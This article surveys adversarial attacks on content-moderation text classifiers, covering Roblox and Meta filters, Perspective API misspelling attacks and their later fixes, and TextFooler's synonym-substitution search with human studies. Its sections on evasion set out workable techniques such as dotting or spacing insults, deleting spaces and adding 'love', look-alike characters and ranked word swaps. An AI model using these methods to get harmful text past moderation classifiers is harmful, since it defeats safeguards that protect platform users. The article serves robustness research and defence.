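# Which adversarial threat models matter for text classifiers in content moderation

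## What a moderation classifier does and how users can try to get past it

Content moderation is the enforcement of a platform's rules on what its users post, such as comments, reviews and chat messages. The rules may forbid insults, threats, spam or the sharing of phone numbers. Large services get too many messages for staff to check them all, so text classifiers do most of the checking. Users of the game platform Roblox, for example, send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day, and Roblox (2025) estimated that moderating them by hand would take hundreds of thousands of people working around the clock. A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to a category, in the simplest case "breaks the rule" or "permitted".

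Some users try to evade a classifier by changing a rule-breaking text so that it passes but its audience still understands it. Researchers usually study evasion by writing an algorithm that alters texts until the classifier's decision changes, and each algorithm relies on assumptions about the users it simulates. A threat model states these assumptions: what an attacker wants, knows, can change and can observe, and what resources they are willing to use. If the assumptions are wrong, developers may defend against the wrong attacks, for example by hardening a filter against computer-generated synonyms when users mostly misspell words.

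### From message to decision

Suppose a football fan types "The referee is an idiot" under a match report, on a site that forbids insults. Software may first tidy the text, for instance by lower-casing it. Some systems also normalise it, converting altered characters and spellings back to a standard form. A tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has a number that points to a vector, a list of values the model learned in training. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite* that language models generally do not process raw text; the sequence of tokens is their whole input.

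The model uses those vectors to compute a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The site needs thresholds to turn that score into an action. It might remove everything above 0.95, queue everything between 0.7 and 0.95 for a human reviewer and leave the rest alone, in which case the fan's comment goes to a reviewer. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the same approach without numbers. The system may remove a post when a violation is nearly certain, and it ranks less certain cases for people to review. In Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system then determines whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to reviewers.

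Human reviewers handle a small and shrinking share of content moderation. TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU without human review in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. At Meta, language models have already replaced half of all human review requests, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

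Live chat leaves no time for a human reviewer, so the filter has to classify each message within milliseconds, before anyone else reads it. Roblox replaces blocked text with hash marks, and since March 2026 it has also replaced some profanity with milder words. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) announced this change.

### The classifiers in use in 2026

Keyword lists are the oldest kind and still common. Discord, a chat service on which communities run their own servers, lets moderators enter up to 1,000 terms per rule in a tool called AutoMod. By default, an entry matches only the exact term, ignoring capitalization but not spaces, so "Test Filter" catches "test filter" but not "testfilter". Moderators can widen an entry with an asterisk, but Discord warns that `*cat*` also flags "scathing" and "locate". To catch deliberate misspellings, they can use regular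 expressions, which describe a pattern of characters instead of a fixed word. YouTube's *Manage your channel’s moderation settings* describes a similar list of blocked words that channel owners can set for comments and live chat. A list is cheap and a moderator can edit it in seconds, but it doesn't take context into account.

An encoder is a neural network that turns text into vectors that reflect how its words relate to one another. Developers fine-tune a pretrained encoder by training it further on their own labelled examples. Roblox (2025) did this with XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a multilingual encoder, to find users who ask for or share personal information. The classifier takes a snippet of chat and outputs a score, which the platform converts to a yes or no. It handles more than 200,000 queries a second at peak, 90% of them in under 0.1 seconds. Roblox built it to catch messages that a list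 of forbidden names would miss, such as a request to look someone up "on yellow sun app".

The newest kind of classifier is a large language model that takes a written policy as part of its input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, which are free to download. The developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. If the rule changes, the developer can edit the policy without retraining the model. An encoder has to be retrained because it learns the rule from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI acknowledges that its models are slow and expensive to run on everything, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them.

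Platforms combine different kinds of moderation systems. Roblox runs a rules-based system that can react to news events within minutes, then a set of small specialised models. Since March 2026, it has also used very large models for messages that the small ones can't classify confidently. OpenAI also puts small, fast classifiers in front of its reasoning model in some domains. If the small model confidently scores a disguised message as harmless, the message never reaches the large model, which might well have recognised it as harmful.

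Meta is moving in the same direction. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says its new systems understand code words, emoji meanings and slang that vary by region, and Bloomberg reports in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) that these systems are based on large language models. Meta's announcement gives performance figures for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but none for code words.

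### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the classifier checks 10,000 comments, of which 100 are insults that break the rule and 9,900 are permitted. It flags 90 of the insults and wrongly flags 99 of the permitted comments.

Recall is the share of rule-breaking texts that the classifier catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted texts that it wrongly flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Even with this low false positive rate, only 90 of the 189 flagged comments are insults, so precision, the share of flagged texts that break the rule, is 48%. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 62% here. At any setting, lowering the threshold to catch more insults also flags more innocent comments.

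Platforms don't simply make their filters stricter because, at their scale, even a low false positive rate can block millions of legitimate messages. The Roblox classifier reached 98% recall at a 1% false positive rate on the company's own test set. If 1% of 6.1 billion daily messages were wrongly blocked, that would be about 61 million a day. Roblox has also said that as little as 0.01% of what users uploaded during most of 2024 triggered a detection, so presumably the test set holds harder cases than everyday chat, or the live filter is set to flag less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrong removals below 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. With hundreds of billions of posts, that could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes.

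Suppose an attacker rewrites the 90 insults that the classifier caught, and 27 of the rewritten versions get past it. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that are misclassified after the attack, which here is 27 out of 90, or 30%. If the classifier still misses the other ten insults, its recall drops from 90% to 63%.

The 30% can be misleading for two reasons. First, a rewrite is an evasion only if it still breaks the rule the original broke, a requirement researchers call label preservation. If 9 of the 27 rewrites no longer insult anybody, the classifier was right to pass them, and only 18 of the 90, or 20%, are real evasions. Second, the calculation assumes that all 90 users rewrite their insults. If only one in ten does, about three insults get through and recall drops to 87%. An experiment with an algorithm can produce the 30%, but estimating the 87% also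 requires data on what users do.

### What goes into a threat model

Much of the vocabulary for describing these attacks comes from research on attacks against neural networks in general. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge of the model, the output the attacker wants, the unit of text that changes (character, word or sentence) and the motive. Describing attacks on moderation classifiers requires a few more categories.

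A user trying to get past the classifier usually wants it to pass a text it would otherwise flag. Someone insulting one person in a chat only needs the message to arrive, but someone who wants a large audience also has to keep the platform from demoting the post.

Attackers differ in how much they know about a classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself and can calculate which change lowers the score most. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's decisions or scores, not its code or weights. Discord keeps its ready-made word lists secret so that people cannot easily work around them, but secrecy may help less than one would hope. In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) had three people mark the words in 100 hateful tweets that a hateful author would be most likely to disguise. They turned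 the answers into a dictionary and used it to alter at most one word per post. Across 12 detection systems, this did almost as much damage as choosing the words from a model's internals. Three annotators imagining what a hateful author would do are weak evidence about real offenders, but the result is plausible because people can guess which word got them blocked.

Users can learn from feedback whether an attempt to get past the classifier worked. AutoMod privately notifies the sender when it blocks a message, and Roblox immediately replaces blocked text with hash marks. Roblox also trained on the resulting retries. It collected messages that got through soon after a blocked one, because some came from users who had kept trying until something worked. Users get much less feedback when a platform demotes their post.

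An algorithm can query a copy of a classifier any number of times, but a person spends time on each attempt and risks a time-out or a suspension. An attack that needs hundreds of tries is therefore more plausible from a patient spammer with many accounts than from an angry fan.

The last condition is that the audience must still understand the message, and the vocabulary borrowed from image research fits this condition badly. In image research, the attacker adds noise η to a picture x so that the altered picture x′ = x + η gets the wrong label. A limit such as ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε keeps every pixel within a small distance ε of its old value. People cannot perceive the difference, so the picture is guaranteed to show what it showed before. Text has no such guarantee, because there is no letter one per cent of the way from "a" to "b", and deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Zhang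 and colleagues therefore treat the visibility of text changes as an obstacle for the attacker, since readers notice them and spell-checkers may undo them.

Users evading moderation often don't need to hide their changes to a post. Readers can see the asterisk in "id*ot" and still understand the word. The evasion works if the classifier flags the original post x but passes the altered post x′, and the intended readers take the same meaning from x′ as they would have from x. Researchers still dispute whether a text attack should also go unnoticed. A post with one or two words starred out is easy to read, but starring out nearly every word makes it hard to decipher, as Aggarwal and Zesch illustrate. How much a user can change also depends on the audience, because regulars of a forum can decode what a newcomer cannot.

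### One insult in six disguises

A perturbation is any change to a text meant to alter a classifier's output. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) sorts perturbations into changes to characters, words and sentences, and mixtures of these. Code words and message splitting should be separate categories, because code words depend on what the audience has learned and message splitting depends on where one message ends.

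| Family | What the fan posts | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | The referee is an idoit | The order of two letters |
| Look-alike character | The referee is an idiot (one Latin letter replaced by its Cyrillic twin) | A character code; the line looks the same on screen |
| Synonym | The referee is a fool | One word |
| Paraphrase | They gave the whistle to a man who can't count to eleven | The whole sentence |
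| Code word | The referee is a teapot | One word, which this forum's regulars read as "idiot" |
| Message splitting | "The referee is an id", followed by "iot" | The place where the message ends |

Misspellings and look-alikes are character-level attacks, which change letters, spacing, punctuation or character codes inside words. Aggarwal and Zesch tried 12 such changes on the word "researcher", including "r-e-s-e-a-r-c-h-e-r" and "rsrchr", and found that inserting characters generally hurt the detectors more than removing them. An altered spelling taken from real users' posts is called a human-written perturbation, to distinguish it from one produced by an algorithm.

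Synonym substitution replaces whole words with words of supposedly similar meaning. When the fan picks "fool", the message is still an insult, but an algorithm that picks neighbouring words from a table of vectors may choose "madman" or "beginner", and the original label may then no longer be correct.

A paraphrase attack rewrites a whole sentence or message while trying to keep its meaning. This too can change how hateful the text seems. Aggarwal and Zesch turn a plain insult to researchers into a remark about "Einsteins" who are not very sharp, and note that some readers might find the new version more hateful because it could hint that the researchers are Jewish.

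A code word is an ordinary or invented word, abbreviation or emoji that an audience has learned to read as something else. "Teapot" is easy to type, but the forum's members had to learn its meaning first, and outsiders won't understand it. Algospeak is the broader habit of using respellings, code words and other wording to avoid moderation that users know of or suspect. It can include several of the families above.

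Message splitting spreads one meaning over several messages, each harmless when read alone. Whether it works depends mostly on how much of the conversation the classifier receives. A filter that processes one line at a time can't catch a fragment like "iot", but the Roblox classifier receives several chat lines at once.

### Why a misspelling can hide a word

A keyword list misses "idoit" because the misspelling is not on the list. A neural network can miss it because of its tokeniser, which gives common words their own tokens and splits rarer strings into fragments. BERT, an encoder from 2018 that many moderation studies use, keeps "boston" whole but splits "bosfon" into "bo", "##sf" and "##on", where the hash marks show that a piece continues a word. This example comes from *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022).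 Similarly, "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", becomes "nat", "##ue" and "##e". The model learned its vector for "nature" from the sentences containing that word in its training data, but it learned the vectors for the three fragments from other words, and according to *Noisy Text Data* (2020), combining them does not give anything close to "nature".

The effect of a typo depends partly on where it falls in the word. "Robustnesss", with an extra letter at the end, splits into "robust", "##ness" and "##s", which leaves the informative part, "robust", intact. That example is from *Adv-BERT* (2020), which also measured how much the choice of word matters. BERT scored 92.9% on a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative. One typo in a random word lowered that to 86.1%, and one typo in the word with the most influence on the model lowered it to 69.0%. An insult filter is vulnerable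 in the same way because its score can depend heavily on a single word.

Look-alike characters cause similar problems. A tokeniser treats a Cyrillic letter as a different symbol from the Latin letter it resembles, so swapping one in can make it split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Altıntaş and colleagues tested such effects by training 14 language models that differed only in their tokenisers and giving them easy multiple-choice questions. In English, the models lost an average of 15% of their accuracy with typos, look-alikes and similar noise, and 53% with decorative Unicode lettering. The one model whose tokeniser converts such lettering to plain letters lost only 11%. Because the questions tested general knowledge, the percentages do not carry over to a moderation filter, but the mechanism does. The remedy also carries over, though only partly. Standard Unicode normalisation converts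 decorative letters to plain ones but leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged, so reversing that swap requires a separate table of look-alikes.

Larger models offer only limited help. Altıntaş and colleagues compared versions of one model with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found average losses of 26%, 26% and 22%. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) also found that larger language models handle typos better but are not immune to them. Changing the tokeniser can help more. ByT5, which works on the raw bytes of a text, lost 4% on English spelling and grammar errors, compared with 11% for the average model, because one wrong letter changes only one byte. However, its input is much longer, at 4.4 tokens per English word against fewer than two for the other models.

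None of these repairs helps with "teapot", because it is a common, correctly spelled word that every tokeniser handles properly. The classifier can flag it only if the surrounding conversation reveals the insult, or if its training examples or written policy include the forum's meaning of the word.

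## Google's Perspective API: misspelling attacks and later fixes

Perspective is a free service that scores how toxic a comment is, from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in early 2017 as an API, which lets other software submit a text and receive its score. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive people out of the conversation. To train the first version, Google and Jigsaw collected millions of comments from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate them from "very toxic" to "very healthy".

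The New York Times and Vox Media built Perspective into their comment systems, and by February 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 test it as a classifier, and most of the others use its scores to measure something else, such as incivility on Twitter or the output of language models. Perspective was a convenient target for attacks because it was widely used, free, and fast, responding in about a tenth of a second. It also returned the score itself, whereas a platform's own filter usually shows users only whether their message went through.

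### Nine sentences on a demonstration page

For *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) typed nine insulting sentences into Perspective's public demonstration page on 24 February 2017. The sentences were the page's own examples, from arguments about climate change, Brexit and the US election. The researchers then altered the insulting words by hand, putting a dot between two letters, doubling a letter, swapping two letters or spacing out the whole word, and resubmitted each sentence. This was a black-box attack in which the researchers saw a score after every attempt.

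All nine toxicity scores fell, from a range of 0.79–0.91 to 0.02–0.20. "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron" dropped from 0.80 to 0.13 when "moron" became "mo.ron". Hosseini and colleagues did not test the altered sentences on readers, but people are unlikely to misread "mo.ron".

Real commenters on some sites may have had the same feedback as the researchers. Hosseini and colleagues point out that publishers could show commenters the score as they typed, and anyone else could practise on the demonstration page. A misspelling that worked in one sentence usually worked in another, so a troll could compile a list once and reuse it with almost no effort. Finding misspellings that worked still took some trial and error, since Perspective handled the researchers' random misspellings of insults fairly well.

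The same paper reports the opposite mistake. Adding "not" to the nine sentences barely changed their scores. For example, "It's stupid and wrong" scored 0.89, and "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 0.83. Disguising the insulting word, by contrast, removed most of the score. Together, the two errors suggest that Perspective was reacting to particular words and largely ignoring what the sentence meant.

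Hosseini and colleagues proposed three defences. Developers could train the model on altered spellings, although they cannot list every variant of every word. They could run a spell-checker first, though this could produce more false positives. They could also temporarily block users after several failed attempts, which slows an attacker's trial and error without changing the classifier.

### Spaces and the word "love"

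Nine sentences altered by hand are too few to show how often such attacks succeed. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) automated their attacks and ran them on whole test sets against seven hate speech classifiers from four earlier papers. Five of the classifiers processed text as words and two as short sequences of characters.

The researchers tried six attacks. Two changed letters, by swapping a pair in the middle of a word or by replacing letters with similar-looking digits. Two changed spacing, by splitting each word in two or by deleting every space. The last two left the hateful text unchanged and added 10 to 50 unrelated words at the end, either common English words or words typical of the harmless texts in the training data. The table gives the F1 score on hateful texts for one classifier of each kind, first under attack and then after the researchers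 retrained it on altered examples.

| Attack | Word-based network (0.70 before attack) | Retrained | Character-based model (0.75 before attack) | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Digits for letters | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Words split in two | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| All spaces deleted | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Common words added | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
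| Harmless-class words added | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The two classifiers used different data (tweets and Wikipedia comments), so the columns are not directly comparable, but the other five classifiers showed a similar pattern. A word-based model treats a text without spaces as a single word that was not in its training data. Retraining cannot help, because each new comment without spaces becomes another unknown word. The character-based model can still detect most of the letter sequences it learned in training.

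Adding words made both kinds of model perform worse. One insult makes a whole sentence insulting, and adding a few pleasant words doesn't change that. But in a classifier that weighs all the words together, the pleasant words offset the insult.

The attack in the paper's title combines the two ideas by deleting every space and adding the word "love". It reduced the F1 of all five word-based models to 0.01 or less and lowered the character-based models from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. Gröndahl and colleagues also tried it on Perspective with the nine sentences from 2017. All nine scores fell below 0.40, the threshold below which Perspective then labelled a comment unlikely to be toxic.

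Eight of the nine run-together sentences scored either 0.35 or 0.37, whatever the insult. Hosseini and colleagues had noticed that Perspective gave about 0.34 to most random strings. Perspective probably couldn't parse the run-together sentences and returned something like a default score, in which case "love" may have contributed little.

One weakness of the attack as a model of what users do is that it makes messages harder to read. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that readers can work out the meaning with some effort, which is plausible for a five-word message but less so for a fifty-word one. Someone who wants to insult a stranger in passing can't count on the stranger to make that effort.

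### The same misspellings in 2018 and 2022

Gröndahl and colleagues also resubmitted the altered sentences from 2017 to Perspective without further changes. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) reports scores from 2022, four years later, for two of those sentences.

| Altered words | Original sentence, 2017 | Altered, 2017 | Altered, 2018 | Altered, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiiot | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
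| mo.ron | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| stuipd | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.82 | – |
| S c r e w | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.78 | – |
| id.iots | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.70 | – |
| i.diots, un.educated | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.79 | – |
| idiiots, nationaalists, l.ies | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.90 | – |
| st.upid, ig.norant | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.53 | – |
| st.upid | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.38 | – |

Most of the improvement had happened by 2018. The average score of the nine altered sentences rose from 0.14 to 0.72, and "idiiot" scored within 0.01 of the correct spelling. Dots inside words still lowered scores, and the sentence with "st.upid" scored 0.38, compared with 0.92 for the same sentence spelled properly.

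Ye and colleagues retested two more attacks, which other researchers had published in 2019. The score for a sentence with one wrong letter in a swear word rose from 0.07 to 0.55, and the score for one that disguised the name Corbyn with look-alike characters rose from 0.27 to 0.74. A site that flags everything above 0.5 would now catch the first sentence, but one that uses a threshold of 0.7, as some studies of toxicity did, would still miss it. Ye and colleagues give no 2022 scores for the correctly spelled sentences, so the misspelling may not be the only reason the first sentence still scores low.

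One example is enough to show that a dot could hide an insult from Perspective in 2017, but a handful of such examples can't show how common the weakness was. Hosseini and colleagues searched for alterations that worked, so their nine successes out of nine are not an attack success rate.

The retest is also too small to show how often disguised insults evade Perspective. All four sentences from 2022 scored above 0.5, but even if they had been a random sample, the true share of evasions could still be as high as 53% (at 95% confidence, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05). In fact, they were published examples that Jigsaw's staff could have read and trained on, and the demonstration page had invited users to correct its scores. Perspective may have learned "idiiot" without learning much about doubled letters in general. Ye and colleagues found that its recall still dropped from 81% to 67% on a larger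 set of toxic comments with misspellings collected from real users.

### The byte-level model

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented change to Perspective, a model that learns during training how to group bytes, the numbers computers use to store characters. Like ByT5, it takes text as bytes and has no fixed vocabulary.

At each position i in the text, the model forms blocks of one, two, three and four bytes. Each block has a vector x, and a small scoring network gives it a weight p, with the four weights adding up to 1. The model then represents the position by the weighted sum

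x̂ᵢ = p₁ᵢx₁ᵢ + p₂ᵢx₂ᵢ + p₃ᵢx₃ᵢ + p₄ᵢx₄ᵢ

and averages neighbouring positions to halve the length of the sequence. The rest is an ordinary transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. An extra "i" in "idiot" alters the blocks around it and leaves the others as they were.

To test the model on disguised text, Lees and colleagues wrote a dictionary of substitutes for every letter, such as "4" or "@" for "a". Vowels could also be replaced with an asterisk or deleted. They then altered each letter in a test set of English news comments with a fixed probability, from 0% to 50% in steps of ten. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. All the models got worse as the share of replaced letters rose. At every level above zero, the byte-level model beat the version of Perspective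 then in use and two other multilingual models. After further training on text with 30% of its letters replaced, its AUC returned to 0.86, about the same as on clean text.

This attack is very different from putting a dot in "moron". At a 30% replacement rate, a five-letter word has a 17% chance of staying intact, and the program garbles "the" as readily as the insult. A user who wants to be understood would disguise only the insult. Lees and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted a controlled comparison between models and did not try to reproduce what attackers really write.

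This model launched too late to explain the recovery of "mo.ron" and "idiiot". Most of the 2017 sentences had recovered by 2018, more than three years before Jigsaw put the model into service on 9 December 2021. Earlier updates must account for that recovery, but the papers that measured it don't identify them. The launch also covered only ten new languages, while English stayed on its existing model, with a plan to move it later. The new model was only slightly better on ordinary English comments, with an AUC of 0.977 compared with 0.974 for the old service.

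A newer model doesn't always handle misspellings better. In *Lost in Distillation* (2022), Chvasta, Lees and colleagues at Jigsaw trained a small, fast English model to imitate a large one. The small model did as well as the large one on ordinary comments, but on HateCheck, a set of test cases designed to expose specific weaknesses, its AUC was 0.66 against the large model's 0.83. Some of the largest losses were on swapped letters and negated insults, both of which Perspective had got wrong in 2017. A company that replaces a model to save computing costs could bring back an old weakness, and its usual accuracy figures wouldn't show it.

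Wording was a separate problem from misspelling. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested Perspective on a benchmark of adversarial meanings after Jigsaw had announced the new model. They found serious shortcomings in several categories of toxic language.

### Scores that changed without notice

Perspective's scores for unaltered text also changed, often without announcement. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test language models. The number of openings scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 in the published 2020 scores to 11,676 in February 2023.

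Many of the corrections were sensible. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. A sentence with a respelled swear word rose from 0.21 to 0.91. So by 2023 the service gave lower scores to unfamiliar but harmless words and was better at detecting some disguised ones. That would fit a move of English to the byte-level model, though it is far from proof.

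These changes affected comparisons unrelated to evasion. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 language models partly by the Perspective scores of their output. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output, one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd. Users couldn't call an older version of Perspective to check, and Jigsaw had told them it couldn't announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers record the date of every score and rescore old texts before comparing them with new ones.

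### The shutdown at the end of 2026

That advice will soon be impossible to follow because Perspective is shutting down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and a drop in the number of people who need a separate service for toxicity. Discourse, which makes forum software, is directing users of its Perspective plugin to moderation by large language models.

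Hartmann and colleagues released an archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, as a fixed baseline for later classifiers. The archive is a poor substitute for the service in research on evasion, because testing an attack means scoring new texts, and the archive covers only texts that already existed. From January 2027 nobody will be able to test a new misspelling on Perspective, or repeat the retests of 2018 and 2022, unless Jigsaw releases the models themselves, as Hartmann and colleagues have asked.

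The possible replacements have problems too. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but its "latest" label can refer to a different model from one month to the next, so attack results would become outdated in the same way. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public competition data. It can be downloaded and kept unchanged, but it covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Researchers could also test attacks on downloadable models that take a written policy, such as Llama Guard, if they save the exact policy text along with the model.

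Testing an attack on a fixed copy of a classifier makes the result repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the attack still works on a live service that its owner keeps updating. Hosseini and colleagues recorded the date of their test, 24 February 2017. Their scores were accurate that day, but most were badly out of date by August 2018. By 2019, the misspelling "idiiot" no longer got past Perspective.

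## Synonym substitution attacks and what human readers made of them

Synonym substitution attacks replace words with ordinary, correctly spelled ones, so a spell-checker can't undo them. It could have undone many of the dots and doubled letters that got insults past Perspective in 2017, which also left the insults visibly damaged. From about 2018, synonym substitution became the most common kind of attack in research on text classifiers. The best-known version fooled a strong classifier on more than 80% of the texts it tried. Most papers that introduced such attacks did little to check whether people still understood the altered texts in the same way.

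### A search with two conditions

Call the original text x and the classifier's decision f(x). The attack searches for an altered text x′ that meets two conditions:

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

Here sim is a similarity score that another program computes, and ε is the lowest score the researchers accept. In moderation, the only label change that matters is from "breaks the rule" to "permitted".

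The limit ε replaces the limit on pixel changes used in image research, but it is much less reliable. No program can directly measure whether readers take the same meaning from the original and altered texts, so researchers use a similarity score instead. If the score overstates how similar the texts are, the search returns texts that the classifier passes because they no longer break the rule.

### How TextFooler chooses its words

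*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that later studies examined most closely. It is a black-box attack, but the attacker needs to see the classifier's scores as well as its decisions. For example, if a classifier gives "The referee is an idiot" a score of 0.83 and flags everything above 0.5, the attacker needs to see the 0.83 as well as the flag.

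TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and measures how far the score drops:

importance of w = score(x) − score(x without w)

Deleting "referee" might lower the score from 0.83 to 0.80, an importance of 0.03, while deleting "idiot" might lower it to 0.10, an importance of 0.73. When a deletion flips the decision, as this one does, the formula also adds the rise in the other label's score, which ranks the word higher. TextFooler ignores words such as "the" and starts with the most important remaining word.

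It then looks up that word in a table of vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It takes up to 50 of the nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and drops any that are a different part of speech from the original word. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the new sentence with the old one using the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns whole sentences into vectors. It drops candidates that make the new sentence too different from the old one.

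Finally, TextFooler submits the remaining sentences to the classifier. If any of them changes the decision, TextFooler keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement word that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word on its list.

The attack cut BERT's accuracy on single sentences in film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about 17% of the words. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so the ranking matters a great deal.

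The search takes an average of 166 queries for a 20-word sentence, 1,134 for a 215-word review and 4,403 for an 885-word news article. An attacker could avoid sending these trial messages by running the search on a private copy of another classifier and posting only the result. But reviews that fooled BERT usually didn't fool two other models, which still classified about 85% of them correctly. TextFooler easily made real news articles look fake to the classifier but had much more trouble making fake ones look real, which is the task that resembles evading moderation.

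TextFooler's search also favours replacements that remove the insult. Suppose "fool" and "moron" both score 0.7 in the sentence about the referee, and "beginner" scores 0.1. TextFooler will pick "beginner" if the similarity checks allow it, because the classifier recognised the real insults. The better a classifier is at recognising insults, the larger the share of attacks counted as successes that insult nobody, unless the similarity checks reject them.

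### A survey of 378 readers

Jin and colleagues had two judges label a mix of original and altered film sentences, based on 100 attacked texts, and the labels agreed for 92% of the pairs. Using so few judges was normal for the field. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) looked at 15 papers that had introduced attacks and found that three involved no human judges, while nine involved between two and twenty.

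For their own study, the researchers recruited 378 adults, 200 of them through a crowdsourcing site, and showed them film and business reviews of at most 50 words. Nine attacks had altered some of the reviews. Each participant read five altered and five unaltered texts in random order. For each text, they judged whether the review was positive or negative, whether the grammar was correct, how clear the meaning was, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they thought a computer had altered it, they identified the changed words. Participants then saw four more altered texts, first alone and later beside the originals.

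Readers disagreed with the official label on 28% of the altered texts. They also disagreed with it on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

Results for individual attacks varied widely around the average. For BAE and CLARE, readers chose the original label only 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Both attacks choose replacements that a language model predicts will fit the sentence, and "awful" fits "The film was ..." as well as "great" does. For TextFooler, the figure was 86%, which was not significantly different from the 89% for unaltered texts.

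Readers thought a computer had altered 60% of the attacked texts, against 21% of the untouched ones, and TextFooler did no better than average. Dyrmishi and colleagues count this as a failure of the attacks, and it would be one for a phishing email. It matters less for most moderation, since a fan insulting a referee doesn't care whether the sentence reads oddly. The fan does need to be understood, though, and the altered texts averaged 2.60 on a four-point clarity scale, against 3.44 for the untouched ones.

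### Tightening the limits until people agreed

A review can stay negative even when its meaning changes, so Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used a stricter test in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Ten judges per pair saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". One of its successful attacks changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

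Jin and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.91 out of 1 for their altered film-review sentences. The wording of the question may explain part of the gap because, as Morris and colleagues point out, people call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

Next they asked people to judge word pairs and text pairs at different levels of computed similarity, and set the limits at levels where people generally agreed that the meaning survived. They raised the minimum similarity between two words to 0.9. They give TextFooler's own limit as 0.5, although it is 0.7 in Jin and colleagues' paper. They raised the minimum for whole texts to 0.98 and used a grammar checker to reject any swap that introduced an error, but left the search itself unchanged.

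The lengths and query counts in the table come from Jin and colleagues, and the rest comes from Morris and colleagues. All the attacks are on BERT.

| Texts | Average words | Queries, original limits | Success, original limits | Success, tightened limits | Meaning rating, original → tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20 | 166 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 → 4.18 |
| Yelp business reviews | 152 | 827 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 → 3.94 |
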